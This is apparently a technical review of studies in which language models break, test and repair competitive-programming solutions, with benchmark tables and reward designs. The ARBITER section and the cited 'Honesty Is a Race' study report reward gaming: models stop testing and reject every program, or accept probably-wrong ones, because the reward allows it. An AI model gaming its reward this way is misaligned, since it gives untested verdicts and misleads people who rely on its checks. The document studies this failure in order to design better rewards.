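| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.4 | 44.2 | 38.8 | 25.7 |
| GPT-5 | 51.8 | 38.1 | 24.0 | 14.0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 50.7 | 36.9 | 25.6 | 20.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 45.9 | 28.2 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 40.3 | 25.4 | 18.8 | 0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31.1 | 20.2 | 12.4 | 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.1 | 9.0 | 6.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 7.3 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 0.1 |

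According to the abstract, even the strongest models miss more than half of the covert errors. This holds for the eight models in the main results but not for GPT-5.2, which appears only in the appendix, where its successes add up to 613 of the 1,046 hard targets. Deng and colleagues measured a higher rate, 67%, for the newer Claude Opus 4.8.

Every model with both scores did worse on covert errors, which standard tests miss, but the difference is moderate. The models broke between 23% and 39% fewer of these hard targets than of the easy ones. The drop would be much larger if the models were only producing the kind of input found in standard test suites.

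The two weakest models also wrote the shortest answers. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 1,600 tokens (pieces of words) per attack and Qwen3-Coder averaged 500, compared with 20,900 for Gemini. Claude may therefore have scored low mostly because it didn't reason at length before answering. More reasoning doesn't always help, though. GPT-5 used nearly 50% more tokens at its high setting than at its default setting and did no better.

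Programs that are too slow were the hardest to break. Gemini succeeded against 35% of them, compared with 48% of programs that print a wrong answer and 56% of programs that crash. Making a program run out of time usually takes a large input, structured so that the program's particular shortcuts don't help.

Hacking was also harder for problems that need a custom checker, where it isn't enough to find an input on which the target and the reference solution disagree. Gemini broke 28% of the targets for these problems and 46% of the others.

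Some of these problems are old, so the models may have seen solutions to them in training. Gemini and GPT-OSS-120B solved fewer of the recent hard problems than of the older ones, but their hacking results were stable across problems from different years. That makes sense, because UOJ doesn't publish the inputs that broke these programs, and a model that remembers the right algorithm still has to find the mistake in someone else's code.

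### Trying again

Xu and colleagues then gave two models repeated attempts at 100 randomly chosen hard targets. Gemini broke 93 of them. As in TCGBench, one success in $k$ attempts is enough, and the usual name for such a score is pass@$k$. As Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain, if each independent attempt at a task succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

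$$1-(1-p)^k,$$

and the score for a benchmark is the average of these chances over all its tasks.

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of breaking one program, 30% for a second and 2% for a third. With one attempt each, its average score is 37%. With ten attempts each, the chances rise to almost 100%, 97% and 18%, for an average of 72%. With a hundred, the third program's chance is 87% and the average is 96%. Putting the 37% average into the formula would give 99% after ten attempts. The true score rises more slowly because the programs still unbroken after the first few attempts are mostly the hard ones.

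Gemini's results show the same effect. Some targets survived a hundred attempts, but if Gemini had a 44% chance against every target, ten attempts each would break more than 99% of them. A program with a 3% chance of being broken on each attempt has only about a 5% chance of surviving a hundred, so Gemini's chance per attempt against most of the survivors was probably below 3%.

One of the surviving programs does its arithmetic modulo 998,244,353, keeping only the remainder after division by this prime. To save time, it merges many connections in a graph into one and stores the result as a fraction, but it never checks whether the denominator is zero. To break it, the attacker must design a graph in which the contributions of many connections add up to a multiple of the prime, which makes the denominator zero. A random denominator would be zero about once in a billion tries, and no simple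 pattern of input produces a zero.

### Why repeated attempts are fair here

Scoring a model by the best of many attempts makes sense only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that having a model answer the same question many times directly improves results when a computer can check the answers.

Without such a check, someone has to pick one of the sampled answers, and the usual ways of picking stopped improving after several hundred samples.

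Unreliable tests also limit the benefit of repeated attempts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examined models that keep writing programs until one passes the tests. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts. On the harder tasks that remained, a program that passed was more likely to be wrong, so when subtle bugs were penalized, further attempts soon brought little benefit or even did harm. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) also notes that the best number of attempts is often small when tests are unreliable.

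The wrong programs that pass in those experiments have covert errors, at least relative to the tests used. In hacking, by contrast, the judge runs the target on each proposed input, so a valid counterexample counts however many attempts came before it. The score therefore fairly measures what a judge with a large budget could find, but it isn't comparable with the record of a Codeforces contestant, who loses points for each failed attempt.

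Repeated attempts make the validator's accuracy more important, because each attempt is another chance to produce an illegal input that the validator wrongly accepts. Illegal inputs were common in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, in which five coding agents wrote tests to break programs that AtCoder had accepted. The researchers confirmed 906 of these programs as wrong, but they dropped another 1,094 because every input that broke them was illegal.

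Xu and colleagues also let GPT-OSS-120B revise its input after a failed hack, using the error message or the target's output as feedback. Ten rounds of this worked about as well as ten independent attempts. Feedback helped a great deal with repair, where a failed attempt returns a test that the new program still gets wrong. A failed hack shows only that the target program handled one particular input.

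### What the attempts cost

A hundred attacks by Gemini cost about 26 dollars per program. Xu and colleagues estimate that heavy sampling costs about one dollar per program. At that rate, attacking all of the roughly 100,000 submissions UOJ receives each year would cost around 100,000 dollars, while running the ordinary tests costs less than 500. They conclude that a judge can't afford to attack submissions on a large scale.

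The conclusion depends heavily on the model and the number of attempts. The paper links the one-dollar figure to 20,000 samples, but at its own prices a dollar buys only about 1,600 attacks by GPT-OSS-120B, or four by Gemini. Ten attacks by GPT-OSS-120B on each of the 100,000 submissions would cost about 630 dollars, not much more than the ordinary tests. GPT-OSS-120B would find fewer errors than Gemini, but a site could easily afford it.

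A site could also save money by attacking only programs with full marks, since the tests have already rejected the others. And because each successful hack becomes a test, the site wouldn't have to pay to find the same mistake again. The AtCoder agents write one set of tests per problem without seeing the programs under audit, so the cost of writing tests grows with the number of problems rather than submissions.

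### Attacking programs that nobody has broken

People had already broken all the hard targets, so the results don't show whether models can find errors that everyone has missed. To test this, Xu and colleagues collected 5,060 programs that pass all of UOJ's current tests, including those added by earlier hacks. They call finding errors in these programs zero-day hacking, after the security term for a flaw that the defenders don't yet know about.

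The main text reports that GPT-OSS-120B found errors in over 10% of these programs. The appendix gives a lower figure of 5.3% (269 of 5,060), with ten attempts per program. The higher figure may come from more attempts, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. The lower figure is safer to use because the appendix includes the count and the number of attempts behind it.

The researchers deliberately favoured problems that people had often hacked, so neither figure is the error rate among full-score programs in general. For each problem, they drew five full-score programs for every hacked program it had in the set of hard targets. Suppose two problems have a thousand full-score programs each. The first has 20 hacked programs in that set, and a model can break 8% of its full-score programs. The second has one hacked program in the set, and the model can break 1%. Drawing equally from both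 gives a rate of 4.5%, but the researchers' method draws 100 programs from the first and five from the second, which gives about 7.7%.

The actual effect was smaller. On 4,854 accepted programs drawn uniformly at random, GPT-OSS-120B broke 200, or 4.1%, again with ten attempts. The selection therefore raised the rate by a little under a third. The effect may have been small because earlier hacks had already strengthened the tests for the often-hacked problems. If the selection raised the higher figure by the same proportion, a rate of 10% would correspond to about 8% in a uniform sample.

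Even 4.1% is striking for a cheap model. At the prices above, and if the attacks were of typical length, the experiment on the uniform sample cost about 30 dollars, or 15 cents per broken program. The 4.1% is a lower bound on the share of wrong programs. The AtCoder audit used a different method and found a similar rate, with 906 wrong programs among the 20,375 it examined (4.4%). The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the audit combined the results of five agents and left out programs that were merely too slow.

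The errors were unevenly spread across problems. GPT-OSS-120B broke more than 5% of the full-score programs in around 30 problems, and more than 10% in around 20. The abstract's "over 5%" refers to those 30 or so problems, not the whole collection. Some of the rates for individual problems are very uncertain. A problem with one program in the hard set contributes at most five programs here, so a single success puts its rate at 20% or more. A teacher or contest organiser could still use a list of these problems to decide which tests to strengthen first.

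The researchers submitted some of the new hacks to the live site. UOJ notified the people who wrote the broken programs, and some of them read the counterexamples and fixed their code.

### Hacking, solving and repairing

REFUTE suggested that breaking a wrong program can be much harder than solving the problem. In UOJ-Bench, every model had a higher success rate at breaking the hard targets than at solving problems. This comparison isn't quite fair either, because some problems have many targets and others have none. The paper also reports hacking success separately for problems the model had and hadn't solved, so both results can be counted over the same 1,046 targets. Of these, Gemini broke 462 and had solved the problems behind 504. GPT-OSS-120B broke 211 and had solved the problems behind 201.

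On this measure, the two tasks were about equally hard. The result probably differs from REFUTE's because the models are newer, many UOJ problems are extremely difficult to solve, and REFUTE's researchers had picked programs that were especially hard to break. REFUTE's large gap therefore doesn't hold for language models in general.

Models broke more targets when they had solved the underlying problem. Gemini broke 60% of the targets whose problems it had solved and 30% of the others. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 33% and 17%. Part of this gap exists because some problems are easier in every respect. Gemini broke 88% of the hard targets from the easiest problems and 31% of those from the most difficult ones. But a model that couldn't solve a problem could often still break a wrong solution to it, presumably because it only had to find one flaw in the program's logic.

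For repair, a model must submit a small change that makes the program pass all the standard and extra tests. Xu and colleagues compared the two abilities on 216 programs with covert errors:

| | Broke and repaired | Only broke | Only repaired | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62 | 37 | 42 | 75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9 | 40 | 12 | 155 |

Gemini repaired 63% of the programs it had broken and 36% of those it hadn't, so the two abilities are related. Yet 42 of its 104 successful repairs were for programs it had failed to break. Xu and colleagues suggest that models can fix errors they can't trigger because they recognise familiar patterns. In C++, for example, `(a-b)%m` gives a negative result when `a` is smaller than `b`, and programmers often write `(a-b+m)%m` to avoid this. A model can make that change without working out which input would make `a` smaller than `b` at that point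 in the program.

Chance probably explains some of these cases too. Each model had one attempt at each task, and Gemini succeeded a little less than half the time at both. At that rate, many programs would have one success and one failure even if the model understood the error equally well in both tasks.

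## UTGen: exposing errors in model-written code without a reference solution

UOJ can check a hack against its reference solution, but a model that has just written a program for a new problem has no reference solution. To test its program, the model has to find an input that exposes the error and work out the correct output. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in the same month as REFUTE, introduced UTGen, a way of training models to write such tests. On 170 subtly wrong programs written by language models, this training raised a 32-billion-parameter model's share of useful tests from 29% to 35%.

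### Taking wrong programs for correct ones

A year earlier, in *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) had asked whether models recognise such errors at all. They studied "counterfeits", wrong programs that a model is fairly likely to write and that pass a weak check. A solution to one of the short Python exercises in HumanEval had to pass at least 10% of an extended set of tests, and a solution to a LeetCode interview problem had to finish in time without crashing. For ODEX, a set of exercises with Python libraries, the code only had to be short and free of syntax errors. Because these checks are weak, people can easily spot many of the counterfeits.

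Each set had five correct programs and five counterfeits per problem, so random guessing would classify half of them correctly. CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 managed about 60%, and most of their errors were counterfeits classified as correct. GPT-4 reached about 80% and showed no bias towards either verdict. In one case it identified that a program ignored capital letters, but accepted the program on the assumption that there wouldn't be any.

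The models also had trouble predicting what a counterfeit would output. One function for checking brackets starts by returning False if the text contains ")", so it returns False on "()". But GPT-4 wrote that the condition didn't apply because the ")" came after a "(". The weaker models often gave the output of a correct program in such cases, even though Gu and colleagues had removed the problem statement from the prompt.

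A model told only that its program was wrong was usually less likely to fix it than to write a correct program from scratch. Repair did best with DeepSeek-Coder on HumanEval, where it was more likely to succeed than a fresh start on 35 of 81 problems.

Gu and colleagues found no sign that models did worse on their own counterfeits than on those of other models, and counterfeits from stronger models were no harder to recognise. They didn't include wrong programs written by people, so their results can't show whether people's or models' errors are harder to spot.

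Models that reason at length have since become much better judges. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, gave 26 models pairs of answers to coding problems, one right and one wrong. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, did better than models of up to 70 billion parameters trained specifically as judges. Still, swapping the order of the two answers could change a model's accuracy substantially. Choosing between two programs is also easier than judging one alone, because the judge knows that exactly one is wrong.

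Some later models make the opposite mistake and reject correct programs. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, tested models on correct programs only. GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of those from HumanEval, but 11.0% when the prompt also asked it to explain its verdict and fix any errors. It accepted 85.4% when the prompt asked it to compare the required behaviour with the actual behaviour. A model that accepted everything would score 100% on this test, so the last prompt may only have made GPT-4o more lenient.

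If the wording of a prompt can change the verdict this much, the verdict alone is weak evidence about a program. A test is more useful because anyone can run it.

### An input and its correct output

Suppose a model tests the largest-sum program that starts `best` at 0. It might write these three tests:

| Input | Target prints | Correct output | Output the model expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3 −7 4 2" | 6 | 6 | 6 |
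| "−4 −2 −7" | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| "−4 −2 −7" | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The second test has an input that exposes the error, but the model predicted the wrong output for it. The target fails this test, so the test appears to work, but a programmer who changed the program to print −4 would replace one error with another. If the predicted output had been 0, the target would have passed and the error would have gone unnoticed.

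Prasad and colleagues therefore use three measures. Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for the expected output, $t$ for the target and $r$ for a correct program. The hack success rate, which they call the attack rate, is the share of tests with $t(x)\neq r(x)$. Output accuracy is the share with $y=r(x)$. The third measure is the share of tests that meet both conditions:

$$t(x)\neq r(x)\quad\text{and}\quad y=r(x).$$

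In the example, the first two measures are 67% and the third is 33%. The researchers use the correct program only for scoring and never show it to the model. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) also distinguishes between triggering a fault and detecting it.

The main test set is a hard subset of MBPP+, a collection of short Python exercises. Prasad and colleagues had several models with 7 to 8 billion parameters write solutions, and kept 170 wrong ones that pass between 50% and 95% of the tests. The table shows percentages for tests written without the wrong program in the prompt (untargeted) and with it (targeted).

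| Model | Test | Breaks the target | Output correct | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Untargeted | 26.3 | 57.3 | 13.5 |
| | Targeted | 39.8 | 40.8 | 14.7 |
| | Targeted, after UTGen | 42.0 | 58.0 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Untargeted | 25.3 | 47.3 | 11.4 |
| | Targeted | 52.0 | 48.4 | 29.4 |
| | Targeted, after UTGen | 56.1 | 59.2 | 34.7 |
| GPT-4o | Untargeted | 23.9 | 57.3 | 17.3 |
| | Targeted | 54.5 | 60.4 | 33.3 |
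| DeepSeek V3 | Untargeted | 24.3 | 63.5 | 17.8 |
| | Targeted | 54.3 | 58.0 | 33.3 |

Reading the program clearly helped the models break it, unlike in TestCase-Eval, where most models did worse after seeing the code. The difference is probably due to the choice of programs, since untargeted inputs broke only about a quarter of them here, which left more room for targeted inputs to do better.

Qwen 7B, though, broke more programs but lost almost as much output accuracy, and the share of useful tests hardly changed. Prasad and colleagues explain that the inputs most likely to expose an error are unusual cases whose correct output is harder to work out. That fits the figures, but the wrong program in the prompt may also have misled the model, since its accuracy fell from 59% to 43% even on the tests that didn't break the target.

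The trade-off is less general than the paper suggests. On this set, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o predicted outputs slightly more accurately for targeted tests than untargeted ones. On a larger set of 325 programs with less subtle errors, the trade-off was severe for all four models the researchers later trained. Qwen 32B wrote useful tests 34.9% of the time without seeing the program and 27.4% after seeing it. When almost any input exposes an error, a model does better to choose one whose output is easy to predict.

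Predicting the output may be a smaller obstacle now. GPT-4o predicted it correctly for 61% of the inputs that broke a target, and the newer models in *VIBEPASS* did so for about 96%, though on different problems. Wrong or weak checks remain common in larger test suites. *TestPrism* (2026) attributes half of 286 failed attempts at writing tests to faulty checks and about a third to missing inputs. In one case, the tests for a bracket parser included unmatched brackets but checked only the number of results, so they accepted a program that discarded valid groups.

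### Training on corrupted programs

To train a model to write both the input and the correct output of a test, Prasad and colleagues needed examples of wrong programs with inputs that break them and the correct outputs. They made these from about 48,000 Python problems with correct solutions, taken from a public training collection. The model wrote two corrupted versions of each solution, then had five attempts to find an input for which the corrupted version and the original produce different outputs.

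For the largest-sum problem, the model might change a correct starting value to `best = 0`. The input "3 −7 4 2" gives 6 with both versions, so it is useless as an example. The input "−5" gives −5 with the original and 0 with the corrupted version, so it goes into the training data with −5 as the expected output. This output comes from the original program, so the model can't introduce a wrong answer.

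To teach the model to reason before it gives an output, the researchers also showed it the finished test and asked it to explain why the output was correct. They put this explanation before the output in the training example. The procedure produced about 30,000 examples for each of the smaller models and nearly 70,000 for Qwen 32B.

The method still relies on correct programs, but only during training. It also assumes that errors a model makes on purpose resemble those it makes by accident. The results support this to some extent, since the errors in the MBPP+ sets were accidental and all the trained models wrote more useful tests for them. On the hard set, the trained Qwen 32B outscored GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, but its lead of 1.4 points corresponds to only two or three of the 170 programs.

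Later, *ATGen* (2025) used reinforcement learning for the same two goals, and *CURE* trained the programmer and the tester together.

### Voting and backtracking

Even after training, about four in ten of Qwen 32B's expected outputs were wrong, so Prasad and colleagues built a debugging procedure, UTDebug, that tries to reduce the effect of these errors. The model works out the output for each input eight times. If the most common answer appears at least four times, it becomes the expected output. Otherwise, UTDebug drops the test.

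Voting removes occasional mistakes. If the model answers −2 five times, −4 twice and 0 once for "−4 −2 −7", voting selects the correct answer, −2. But if the model misreads the problem and allows empty runs, it will answer 0 nearly every time. The target also prints 0, so the test doesn't expose the error. *Coding Triangle* (2025) found a related weakness when models judged test cases. The models recognised most official tests as correct, but when they misjudged their own tests, they usually did so by accepting a wrong one.

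The procedure normally collects three tests. It picks one that the program fails, shows that test to the model and asks for a repair. It then runs the new version on all three tests and keeps the repair only if more of them pass than before. It repeats this for up to three rounds.

Suppose the program fails the test "−4 −2 −7", and the model changes it to print the largest single number. The new version correctly prints −2 for that test, but it prints 4 instead of 6 for "3 −7 4 2", which the old version got right. If these are the only two tests, both versions pass one, so the procedure rejects the change. It can still reject a good repair or accept a bad one if the tests' expected outputs are wrong.

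Voting and backtracking both helped, and voting helped more. With tests from the trained Qwen 7B, the procedure repaired 37.5% of the 325 programs. That fell to 34.4% without backtracking and 26.2% without voting. Without voting, untargeted tests led to more repairs (30.8%) than the trained model's tests. Tests that target difficult cases evidently need voting, or their wrong answers outweigh their advantage.

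### Better tests, better repairs

Prasad and colleagues measured repairs on the two MBPP+ sets and on HumanEvalFix, which has 158 programs with errors that people introduced deliberately. These errors are crude, and every program fails all its tests. The table gives the percentage of programs that pass all of the separate, trusted tests after three rounds of debugging. When it was given no tests for debugging, the model had to rely on its own explanation of what was wrong.

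| Model | Tests used as feedback | HumanEvalFix | MBPP+ | MBPP+, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 52.5 | 23.1 | 16.5 |
| | Untargeted | 79.8 | 34.8 | 17.1 |
| | Targeted | 75.3 | 32.9 | 24.1 |
| | Targeted, after UTGen | 82.9 | 37.5 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | None | 79.1 | 39.1 | 32.9 |
| | Untargeted | 84.8 | 49.5 | 22.9 |
| | Targeted | 85.4 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| | Targeted, after UTGen | 88.6 | 54.2 | 45.3 |

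On the hard set, the 32B model gains 12.35 points over debugging without tests, though the abstract wrongly describes this as its gain over other ways of generating tests. Its gain over targeted tests from the same model before training is 4.7 points, or eight programs. That difference alone could be chance, but the trained models also beat their untrained versions in the other eleven comparisons, which cover four models and all three datasets.

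The 32B model was worse at repairing programs in the hard set with untargeted tests than with no tests. Most of these tests don't expose the error, and if a program passes every test the model has written, the procedure stops and leaves it unchanged.

The tests can also help choose among several programs. The researchers had Qwen 7B write ten solutions to each problem, pooled the tests the model wrote for them, and picked the solution that passed the most. On HumanEval+, tests from the trained model led to a correct choice for 88.0% of problems, compared with 83.5% for a separate model trained to score answers and 81.6% for a single solution. The advantage over the scoring model is seven problems out of 158.

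### Comparing a program with its variants

A model can find the expected output by writing another program and running it, rather than by reasoning. This avoids arithmetic errors and works for inputs too long to trace by hand. Liu, Chen and colleagues built TrickCatcher on this idea in *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Bugs in Plausible Programs* (2025). An early version, *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Tricky Bugs* (2024), appeared before UTGen.

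TrickCatcher looks for covert errors, so the target has already passed the existing tests. The model reads the problem statement and the target, then writes several variants of the target, repairing any suspected errors. TrickCatcher discards variants that fail the existing tests. The model also writes an input generator from the problem statement, and TrickCatcher runs the target and the remaining variants on each generated input.

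In the paper's example, a program must check whether three numbers from 1 to 10 are 5, 5 and 7 in some order. The faulty program only checks whether they add up to 17, so on the input "5 4 8" it prints "YES" when the correct answer is "NO". A hundred random inputs will almost certainly include one like this, because 72 of the 1,000 possible inputs add up to 17 without being the right numbers, but it is hard to know that "YES" is wrong without a reference solution.

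Suppose two of three variants keep the faulty sum check and the third compares the sorted numbers with 5, 5, 7. A majority vote among the variants would choose "YES" and miss the error. TrickCatcher discards every output that matches the target's and takes the most common remaining output, which is "NO". Liu and colleagues adopted this rule because variants written from the target often contain the same mistake.

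### What a disagreement proves

If a problem has only one correct output for each input, two programs that disagree on a legal input can't both be right. The disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong, and both may be. As with the brute-force programs in REFUTE, agreement doesn't prove the programs correct, because they can make the same mistake.

Even so, to be useful, a variant only needs to be right on an input where the target is wrong. Among the variants that supplied a correct output for at least one successful test, 23.2% in a set of human-written targets and 15.0% in a set of model-written ones were wrong on some other input.

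Liu and colleagues tested TrickCatcher on 366 human-written programs from the TrickyBugs dataset and 151 model-written programs that pass the original HumanEval tests but fail an extended set. GPT-3.5 wrote the variants and generators. An alarm is a test that the target program fails. Precision is the share of alarms that have a legal input and a correct expected output. Recall is the number of correct alarms divided by the sum of correct alarms and tests that raise no alarm. The table gives both as percentages, with ten variants for methods that use them.

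| Method | Human-written C++ (251): recall / precision | Human-written Python (115): recall / precision | Model-written Python (151): recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking GPT-3.5 for a test | 3.8 / 6.3 | 3.8 / 8.9 | 1.2 / 8.3 |
| Majority vote among variants | 15.5 / 60.8 | 23.2 / 70.3 | 22.3 / 90.4 |
| TrickCatcher | 29.4 / 69.6 | 29.1 / 77.8 | 37.1 / 83.1 |

When GPT-3.5 wrote the whole test itself, more than nine in ten alarms were false. TrickCatcher reduced that share to between two and three in ten by running program variants. Replacing GPT-3.5 with DeepSeek V3 raised its precision on the model-written programs to 90.4% and its recall to 44.0%.

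Recall here counts tests rather than programs, so it isn't a hack success rate. In the example with 5, 5 and 7, even perfect variants would give a recall of only about 7%, although a hundred inputs would nearly always expose the error. Scores are higher on model-written programs, but those programs solve short Python exercises while the human-written ones come from programming contests, so the higher scores don't mean that models' errors are easier to find.

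Much of the improvement over majority voting came from better inputs. The voting method had GPT-3.5 write inputs directly, and 40.1% of inputs written this way were illegal. On the C++ programs, switching the full system from direct inputs to a generator raised precision from 47% to 70%. Showing the model the target when it wrote variants raised recall from 26% to 29% but lowered precision from 76% to 70%.

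*HARDTESTGEN* reports that its tests beat an adapted version of TrickCatcher on 209 model-written programs. But the adaptation used a correct program as the target, so under TrickCatcher's rule every expected output would be wrong. Unless the adaptation also changed that rule, the comparison is weak evidence about the original method.

TrickCatcher has the same weakness when the target is correct. Liu and colleagues ran it on correct programs with a hundred inputs each. It raised an average of 2.57 false alarms per program with two variants and 5.00 with ten, because a single faulty variant is enough to cause one. Under majority voting, false alarms from wrong expected outputs fell from 14.01 with two variants to 1.67 with ten. Illegal inputs caused about 26 more under majority voting and none in TrickCatcher. Someone who doesn't know whether the target is wrong might therefore do better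 to combine TrickCatcher's input generator with a majority vote, although this would miss errors that most of the variants share.

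## ARBITER and USACO-JUDGE: programs that may or may not be wrong

Most of the systems so far attacked programs already known to be wrong. Someone checking a new program doesn't know whether it is wrong, and TrickCatcher's false alarms on correct programs show why that matters. In October 2026 Deng and colleagues built USACO-JUDGE, a benchmark in which a model reads a problem and a program, decides whether the program is correct and, if not, writes an input that breaks it. They also trained a 35-billion-parameter model called ARBITER for this task, which raised its overall hack success rate from 40.61% to 62.67%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 75.69% and GPT-5.5 reached 81.51%, both without being able to run code.

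### Deciding before attacking

ARBITER can run Python and shell commands in an isolated sandbox. It can compile the target program, write a brute-force solution and compare their outputs on thousands of inputs. It has no access to the official tests, the reference solution, the validator or the checker. To finish, it submits a verdict, a diagnosis in ordinary language and an input generator. The verdict is either "accepted" or one of five types of failure. ARBITER leaves the generator empty if its verdict is "accepted" or that the program won't compile.

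A judge built on UOJ's software only then runs the generator, validates the input and compares the target's output with that of a reference solution. ARBITER never receives the result. Unlike a model trained with UTGen, it doesn't have to submit the expected output, but it still has to work out the correct output before it can determine that the target's is wrong.

In the UOJ-Bench prompt, Xu and colleagues tell the model that the code is buggy. Deleting that sentence wouldn't be enough to test whether a model can tell correct programs from wrong ones, because every program in the hacking task is wrong. A model that rejects everything would get every verdict right without finding a counterexample.

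Training on wrong programs alone has a similar flaw. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small code model to label short Python functions as correct or buggy and to support each "buggy" label with a counterexample. The model initially recognised 80% of the correct functions, but after 30 steps of reinforcement learning on buggy functions only, it called every correct function buggy. This was a single run, but the result is easy to explain, since nothing in the training rewarded the model for recognising correct code.

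### 900 programs, a third of them accepted

USACO-JUDGE consists of 900 C++ programs for 39 problems from the 2026 contests of the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO). Five language models and five human contestants wrote the programs. The models are Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The official tests accept 300 programs and reject the other 600.

The easy part has 270 programs for problems from the two lower divisions, and the hard part has 630 for problems from the two upper divisions and the USACO Open. Within each part, every problem contributes the same number of programs. USACO gives partial scores, so Deng and colleagues could spread the rejected programs across the whole range, from those that fail most tests to near-misses with 80 to 99 points. To get varied programs, they usually started with the fastest one for each problem and score range, then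 repeatedly added the one least similar to those already chosen, judging similarity by the code's text and structure and its running time on each test. This selection keeps a common mistake from dominating the benchmark, which can happen in TestCase-Eval, but it also means the scores don't estimate how a model would do on an ordinary mix of submissions.

USACO publishes its tests and solutions but no validators, so experienced contestants wrote a validator for each problem and checkers for the six problems that allow several correct outputs. The researchers then judged every program again and kept only those that got the same score.

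Verdict accuracy is the share of programs that a model correctly accepts or rejects. Since two thirds of the programs are wrong, a model that rejected everything would score 66.7%, and some of the models below do no better.

### A reward for the verdict alone

Deng and colleagues trained ARBITER on 20,000 programs that language models had written for 6,145 other problems. The official verdict was "accepted" for only 15% of them. Nearly half of the rest scored between 76 and 99 points, so their errors were probably subtle.

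The simplest scheme rewards the model when its verdict matches the official one. In a trial run with this scheme, the average reward rose, but verdict accuracy on separate problems stayed between 56% and 58%. The model also mostly stopped testing. Its average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 per program to less than one, and the share of attempts without any tool call rose from 45% to over 70%. Because 85% of the training programs were wrong, the model could get an average reward of 0.85 by rejecting every program.

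The final reward pays very little for a rejection without proof:

| What the judge confirms about a rejection | Reward |
|---|---|
| The official tests also reject the program | 0.05 |
| The input generator runs | 0.05 |
| The input is legal | 0.10 |
| The input breaks the program | 0.75 |
| The type of failure matches the official verdict | 0.05 |

Suppose the target is the largest-sum program that starts `best` at 0. If ARBITER rejects the program and submits "-5", it earns the full 1.00. If it rejects the program but submits "3 −7 4 2", which the program handles correctly, it earns 0.20. Accepting the program earns nothing. If the target is instead a program that the official tests accept, accepting it earns 1.00. The diagnosis earns nothing in either case, but a diagnosis longer than 1,000 tokens incurs a penalty of 0.05.

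*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) uses a related method to train one model both to solve problems and to write tests. Each test's expected output should match that of a correct solution, and a given wrong program should fail to produce it. The model therefore has to predict the output as well as write the input, as in UTGen.

### When accepting pays

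ARBITER's reward has a side effect. Suppose the model has searched for a while and found nothing, and let $c$ be the chance that the program is correct. Accepting it earns $c$ on average. Rejecting it with a legal but useless input earns $0.2(1-c)$, assuming that rejecting a correct program earns nothing. Accepting is better when

$$c>0.2\,(1-c),\qquad\text{that is, when } c>\tfrac{1}{6}.$$

A model that can break three quarters of the wrong programs in the training set would fail to break about 36 out of every 100 programs, of which 21 are wrong and 15 are correct. A program it fails to break is therefore correct with a probability of about 41%, so the reward favours accepting a program that is probably wrong.

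As a remedy, Deng and colleagues tested a penalty of 0.5 for accepting a wrong program. In the calculation above, the penalty would raise the threshold from 17% to 41%. On the hard part of USACO-JUDGE, it raised the share of accepted programs that were acceptable from 77.8% to 81.0%, but the share of acceptable programs that the model accepted fell from 76.7% to 62.9%. The researchers left the penalty out because a verifier that rejects too many correct programs is also of little use, though which error is worse depends on the application.

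Bottman and Oblomkov studied a harsher version of the problem, in which answering "correct" always earns a fixed reward $b$, even if the program is wrong. A working counterexample earns $r$. If the model's counterexamples work with probability $p$, attacking a wrong program earns $pr$ on average, which is more than answering "correct" earns when $pr/b>1$. With $p=0.7$, $r$ has to be at least 1.43 times $b$. In their experiments, no run with $pr/b$ above 1 ended with the model calling nearly every wrong program correct, although runs just above 1 moved in that direction at first.

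Rewarding counterexamples much more heavily caused the opposite error. With $pr/b=2$, the two code models still recognised 79% and 78% of correct programs after 100 steps, about as many as before training, but with $pr/b=3$ they recognised only 45% and 52%. Each figure comes from one run of a model with three to four billion parameters on simple functions with artificial bugs, so the exact limits won't carry over to ARBITER.

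ARBITER mostly avoids giving a fixed reward for "accepted", because the judge runs the official tests before rewarding that answer. But accepting a program with covert errors still gives a reward of 1.00. Breaking the program gives about 1.10, including a bonus of 0.10, so an attack is worth trying only if it has about a 91% chance of success. An attack can meet that threshold if the program has already failed in the sandbox, but with weaker evidence of an error, the model has little incentive to keep looking.

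During training, ARBITER's answers kept getting longer, and within 50 steps the share that ran out of time rose from 13.6% to 26.6%. To counter this, the researchers subtracted 0.6 from the reward of a successful answer if it was longer than three quarters of the best answers to the same task. They applied this penalty only when at least a quarter of the attempts had earned the top reward, so a rare success on a difficult program kept its full reward. When the penalty was left on permanently, the answers eventually became too short and the hack success rate fell from 62.3% to 59.1%, so the researchers switched it on for 20 steps at a time.

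### Results on both benchmarks

The table gives hack success rates for both benchmarks, followed by verdict accuracy on USACO-JUDGE, all as percentages. The last column gives the average output cost per program. "Tools" marks the models that could run code.

| Model | UOJ-Bench, easy | UOJ-Bench, hard | USACO-JUDGE, easy | USACO-JUDGE, hard | All targets | Verdict accuracy | Cost (US cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
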